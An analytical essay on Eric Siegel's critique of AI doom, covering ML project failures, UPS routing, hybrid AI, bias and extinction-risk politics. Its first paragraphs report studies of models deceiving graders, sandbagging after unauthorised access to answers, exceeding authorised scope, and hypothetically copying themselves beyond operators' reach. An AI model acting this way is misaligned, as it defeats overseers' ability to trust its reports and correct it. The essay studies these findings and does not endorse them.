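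A late version of the model broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the rates were 40% and 24%. Further training had made the model's honesty depend more on which behaviour it believed the grader rewarded. In one transcript, the late version called its plan "explicit deception" and carried it out. This is better evidence on the "stupid superintelligence" objection than GPT-4o's answer about tumours, because the model understood what the people in charge wanted and did something else.

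The result comes from a single training run of an older model on short programming tasks, and the invented documents may have changed the model in other ways. It doesn't show how often a finished product would lie, but it does raise a problem for the "fix it" half of Siegel's remedy. A model that is honest only when graded can behave in training exactly like one that is always honest, so correcting the bad behaviour may only teach the model what the grader checks.

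People also have to notice the error before they can take anything offline. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, which describes a model gaining unauthorised access to the answers to a task. The model then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Anthropic caught this case, but the attempt at concealment makes it harder to be confident that no others have gone unnoticed.

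The best recent example in Siegel's favour is GPT-6.1 Astra. In late September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model, which had fallen short on safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said it did worse than its predecessor on two tests, which covered staying within the scope that users had authorised and reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead. The company found a fault, held the model back and brought out another, much as Siegel said people would. However, the public had not yet come to rely on the model, and OpenAI's tests could detect the fault. The episode also shows that newer models don't automatically become easier to control.

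### What Hinton and Bengio fear

Since leaving Google, Hinton has tried to convince governments, companies and citizens that his life's work might lead to human extinction, according to the introduction to a 2025 interview, *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World*. At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said that intelligent agents would quickly develop two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control. This is Bostrom's idea of instrumental convergence. Hinton doesn't expect people to keep control by force, because he thinks machines much smarter than people would find ways around any restraint. He suggested giving them "maternal instincts", because the only example he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother.

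Bengio is more concerned with the decision to build agents at all. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues argue that current training methods could produce systems that pursue goals nobody intended. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and answer questions without taking actions, and could also check AI agents' plans. In June 2025 Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the idea.

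Hinton would therefore keep powerful agents and make them care about people, while Bengio would rather have a powerful system with no goals of its own. Højmark's results suggest that it would be hard to tell whether Hinton's agents really cared or only behaved in ways that earned a good score. Companies may prefer agents that do the work to Bengio's system, which would only give advice. But neither man's main concern depends on a machine rebelling out of spite or misunderstanding its instructions, so Siegel's 2019 objections don't address it.

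### From misbehaviour to extinction

The experiments show that training can produce models that knowingly act against their developers' wishes, for example by breaking a promise in a coding exercise. That behavior is far from causing human extinction, and the experiments don't show that any model aims to gain power over people or could do so.

*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) reviews *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Kraus examines the steps missing from that argument and replies that "intelligence is not the same as power". Companies can protect their models from theft, biology laboratories can tighten security, and cheap AI systems can monitor more capable ones. A rogue machine might also face billions of other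 AI agents, though Yudkowsky and Soares think those could side with it.

In the book's story, disaster begins with a machine that can solve the Riemann hypothesis and has barely been tested by its makers. Alpöge has since found a computer-checked proof of the hypothesis with Claude, and OpenAI withheld a model that same autumn because of its test results. That part of the story now looks too pessimistic about the people involved. But Kraus doesn't declare the sceptics right, because even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high. Siegel's remedy is particularly weak here because engineers usually learn to fix systems by watching them fail, and nobody could learn from a failure that killed everyone.

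### Attacks that people design

Siegel's exception for human cyber attackers is broader than it first appears, because an off switch doesn't protect anyone when the person running the system wants to cause damage. In April 2026, Anthropic cited a leap in Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability and offered the model only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

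The restricted release supports Siegel's view that people can decide how a dangerous system is used, at least for a couple of months. It also makes his exception harder to separate from the scenario he rejects. If AI makes hacking easier, the damage human attackers can do depends partly on how capable AI becomes. A machine that could break into other computers on request would also have a skill it would need to copy itself out of its operators' reach. If it did that, taking the original offline would no longer be enough to stop it.

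## Does talk of superintelligence distract from present harms and useful projects?

Siegel also objects that talk of superintelligence draws companies away from machine learning projects that would make money. This is his main complaint about its present effects, and the theme of much of his writing since 2023. Other critics of AI doom complain that fear of extinction distracts lawmakers and the public from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions about loans or parole. The two complaints don't depend on each other, and Siegel has touched on the second only briefly.

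### From a label to a failed project

Siegel argued in a June 2023 Harvard Business Review article that labeling machine learning projects such as fraud detection "AI" makes them more likely to fail. The label suggests human-level ability, so managers expect too much and lose sight of which operation the model is supposed to improve. Without that goal, most projects fail to deliver value. He also expects people to turn against everything called "AI" when the hype fades, including the predictive models that work. For these reasons, he wants companies to call such projects "ML".

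It is plausible that a project without a clear purpose will probably fail. Siegel's claim that the "AI" label causes the loss of purpose is weaker, because he doesn't test it by comparing projects called "AI" with similar projects called "ML".

### What saved the miles at UPS

Siegel's favourite example of a project that paid off is the delivery company UPS. Fast Company credits UPS with saving 185 million miles and $350 million a year, "in large part" through an ML system that predicts where packages will go. In *To Deploy Machine Learning, You Must Manage Operational Change* (2023), Siegel gives the prediction model less of the credit.

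A typical UPS centre must divide about 16,500 packages among 55 trucks. Planning starts the evening before, when up to 30% of the next day's deliveries are not yet in the system. The model therefore estimates the chance of a delivery at each of 200 million American addresses. The planning software adds the most likely deliveries to the known ones and revises the plan about every two minutes as packages arrive.

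This system, Package Flow Technology, saves 85 million miles a year. Jack Levis, the UPS manager who oversaw it, informally credits the prediction model with 10% to 25% of that, or roughly 9 to 21 million miles. The rest came from related changes, such as planning all of a centre's trucks together. In an interview with SmartData Collective, Levis also partly credited telematics, the data that vehicles send back from the road.

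The total of 185 million miles includes the effect of a later system called ORION, which works out each driver's route. The business academic Tom Davenport called ORION "arguably one of the largest O.R. projects in the world", according to INFORMS (2021), the professional society for operations research. Operations research, or "O.R.", is the mathematics of planning, a field older than machine learning. On Levis's estimate, the prediction model accounts directly for about 5% to 12% of the total, although ORION also made the model's predictions more useful.

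Saving millions of miles of driving is still a good result for a prediction model, so the UPS case supports Siegel's view that unglamorous projects can be worthwhile. It isn't evidence that hype makes such projects fail. Package Flow Technology was in trouble by 2005 because experienced loaders kept moving packages to the trucks they thought best. UPS responded with scorecards and a training team that grew to about 450 people, and it moved some loaders to areas where they wouldn't recognise the addresses.

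### Why projects fail

The claim that eight in ten machine learning projects fail comes from data scientists' recollections, not from a count of projects. In *Models Are Rarely Deployed* (KDnuggets, 2022), Siegel reported a poll in which most respondents said that at least 80% of the models they and their colleagues had meant to deploy were never deployed.

The consultancy Rexer Analytics asked in more detail in 2023, in a survey that Siegel helped to shape and reported in *Survey: Machine Learning Projects Still Routinely Fail to Deploy*. Only 22% of data scientists said that models meant to make a new process possible usually reached deployment, and 43% said that at least 80% of such models failed to deploy. For models of all kinds, including updates to ones already in use, 32% said that theirs usually did.

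The timing is weak evidence against the idea that hype is the main cause of failures. The KDnuggets article appeared in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT. Siegel told Fast Company that the hype then got "about 10 or 20 times worse". If hype caused most failures, they should have become much more common, but the 2023 survey shows no sign of this. The evidence is weak because the two surveys had different questions and respondents, and many of the projects covered in 2023 must have begun before ChatGPT. Siegel can also reply that AI hype was already a problem before 2022.

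In interviews, Siegel mainly blames a gap between data scientists and managers. A data scientist might report that a model scores 0.887 on a technical measure of accuracy, but the manager needs to know how many customers it would keep or how much money it would save. The manager must then approve the model on faith or cancel it. The Rexer results fit this explanation. Only 48% of respondents said their organisation always or usually measured the performance of such projects, and only 49% said managers always or usually knew enough to make a well-informed decision about deployment.

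Siegel connects this gap to hype in *Antidotes to AI Hype*, a 2024 episode of the podcast Money Isn't Everything. He says people are so enamoured with the technology that they forget to plan how they will use it. He also thinks hype makes a cancelled project easier to hide. Both effects are plausible, but a manager can be too excited about a fraud-detection model without believing in AGI. Siegel's evidence therefore supports a complaint about careless enthusiasm much better than one about talk of superintelligence.

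Siegel sells a remedy for this gap through Gooder AI. That is a reason to check his evidence, but it doesn't refute his argument. The survey respondents described much the same problem.

### Has generative AI taken the money?

Talk of AGI could also hurt useful projects by drawing budgets toward generative AI. Consultants writing in Fortune (2024) warned that companies' habit of separating generative AI from predictive AI threatened investment in predictive AI, despite its proven returns.

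By 2026 Siegel was more cheerful. He wrote in *Predictive AI Thrives, Despite GenAI Stealing The Spotlight* that generative AI attracts far more research and start-up investment than predictive AI, but that companies "have already been prioritizing predictive AI more than I had realized". His evidence was the proposals that speakers had sent to his conference, which are a poor sample because the conference began as Predictive Analytics World and presumably attracts people who work on prediction. But if he is right, companies have largely resisted the distraction he warned about. He even argues that the popularity of generative AI helps predictive AI, because companies need predictive models to make generative ones reliable.

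### Hybrid AI

That combination is called hybrid AI. Siegel argues in the Machine Learning Times that even an error rate of 5% or less can make it too risky to let generative AI process healthcare claims or serve customers on its own.

Suppose an insurer has a language model process 1,000 claims, and it gets 50 wrong. A predictive model, trained on claims that staff checked in the past, scores each result for how likely it is to be wrong. The insurer sends the riskiest 150 to its staff, who find 40 of the 50 errors. The other 850 go through automatically with 10 errors among them, a rate of about 1.2%. If each error costs $200, each review costs $10 and reviewers correct every error they see, the options compare as follows:

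| Approach | Claims reviewed | Errors left | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 50 | $10,000 |
| Review everything | 1,000 | 0 | $10,000 |
| Review 150 at random | 150 | 42.5 on average | $10,000 |
| Review the riskiest 150 | 150 | 10 | $3,500 |

Checking claims at random saves no money here, because one claim in twenty is wrong and a review costs a twentieth as much as an error. All the savings come from how well the risk model selects claims to check. They would shrink if the language model began making unfamiliar kinds of mistakes. Average costs are also a poor guide when one missed error could be disastrous, and a risk model trained on ordinary mistakes might miss deliberate concealment of the kind Anthropic found in Claude Mythos Preview.

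The method is also useful outside business. Kraus's suggestion that cheap AI systems could monitor more capable ones relies on the same idea, so people who fear losing control of AI also have reason to want better risk models.

Siegel's case for the human reviewer depends partly on how often models fail today. In early 2026 he cited a test by the start-up Mercor in which the best system, Gemini 3 Flash, completed only 24% of the tasks, one of which was to work out a financial ratio from a company's files. Google has since released several newer models. Siegel also wrote in 2025 that as AI improves, human work will be increasingly limited to complex tasks that machines can't handle, which is hard to reconcile with his later claim that nobody is making headway toward AGI.

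### Has the disillusionment come?

In 2023 Siegel wrote, "Another era of AI disillusionment is nigh." He also quoted the data scientist Usama Fayyad, who had predicted at Siegel's conference in June 2022 that a third AI winter would come within five years, that is, by June 2027.

The AI winter Siegel forecast had not come by early December 2026, and interest and funding had grown greatly since he predicted it. The Next Web reported in November that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier. By Bloomberg's count in late October, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion in future spending, mostly to build and run data centres.

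The finances are less secure than the revenue suggests. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss for that quarter was $10.9 billion, more than its revenue, and The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months. By about late 2025 Siegel was warning of a financial crash, in *Our Last Hope Before The AI Bubble Detonates*. He may yet be right, but a crash wouldn't show that AI progress had been an illusion. Investors can lose fortunes on a technology that works, as they did with internet companies in 2000.

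Evidence from programming gives Siegel more support. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Siegel has long described the same gap between impressive technical output and actual use in predictive modeling. Still, 30% more releases is a substantial gain, and it hardly suggests that companies would have been better off ignoring generative AI.

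### Siegel on bias and regulation

Siegel has said little about whether fear of superintelligence draws attention away from present harms. In his 2019 essay, he urged lawmakers not to regulate on the basis of "AI", which fits his view that the word has no definite meaning. He wrote in his 2024 Forbes article on the Great AI Myth that the promise of AGI within decades "gravely misinforms the public and misguides legislation", but he gave no example of such legislation.

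He has written much more about the harms themselves, most of which come from the predictive technology he promotes. In *6 Ways Machine Learning Threatens Social Justice* (2020), also published by Big Think, he discusses COMPAS, software that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Among defendants who did not reoffend, it flagged 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants. Such a gap can arise even when a flag is equally likely to be correct for both groups.

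Suppose police later rearrest 500 of 1,000 defendants in group A and 200 of 1,000 in group B. In each group, a model flags 70% of the people police rearrest, and 70% of its flags are right. In group A it flags 500 people, 150 of them wrongly, which is 30% of the 500 people police did not rearrest. In group B it flags 200 people, 60 of them wrongly, which is 7.5% of the 800 people police did not rearrest. Someone has to decide whether it matters more that the model's flags are equally accurate in both groups or that people who are not rearrested are equally likely to be flagged.

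In *4 Ways Machine Learning Can Perpetuate Injustice* (2024), Siegel calls for equal rates of wrongful flags across protected groups, a ban on models that use race or another protected characteristic as an input, and a right to an explanation, at least from public bodies. He blames the lack of progress on companies that make vague promises of fairness to protect their image. Neither article blames people who worry about extinction.

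### Do warnings of extinction crowd out other worries?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, report three experiments that tested the idea on 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. Participants then rated statements about what AI could do, what it was likely to do, and how serious the results would be.

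The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which people thought more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read. In the second experiment, people who read about extinction did rate the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which suggests some distraction. But this difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses, and the larger third experiment found no such effect.

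The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about bias or job losses. But participants could rate both kinds of risk highly without having to choose between them, while a parliament has limited time and a research funder has a limited budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

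### What lawmakers do

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) argue that the distraction happens in institutions. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. Few of the papers considered politics, infrastructure or the power of large technology companies. They argue that such speculation hinders efforts to regulate present harms, and point to its influence on politics. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction in a 2023 speech, and Bengio later chaired a working group on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In California, the Center for AI Safety helped draft SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests for AI models.

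These examples show that the fear has reached lawmakers, but not that they neglected anything else because of it. California is closer to a counterexample. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues point out in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk and signed several on current problems such as deepfakes. They also find no evidence that talk of extinction caused the boom in AI investment, and think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the talk and the boom. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so he has an interest in the outcome, as Siegel does, but that doesn't make either argument wrong.

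*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) asks why people shouldn't care about both short-term and long-term risks. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the political and social harms of existing AI could make other existential risks worse. Some measures would help with both kinds of risk. A company that must test its models and report failures is more likely to notice both a biased model and one that deceives its supervisors.

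But the overlap isn't complete. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some measures, such as removing biased material from training data, might do little to prevent a catastrophe, so governments and researchers will sometimes have to choose. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) recommends spending most of the limited time and money on urgent harms, while continuing research on models that pursue the wrong goals. It justifies this partly by claiming there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary technician. OpenAI's agents now finish so much research work unaided that there may be less time to prepare than Brookings assumed.
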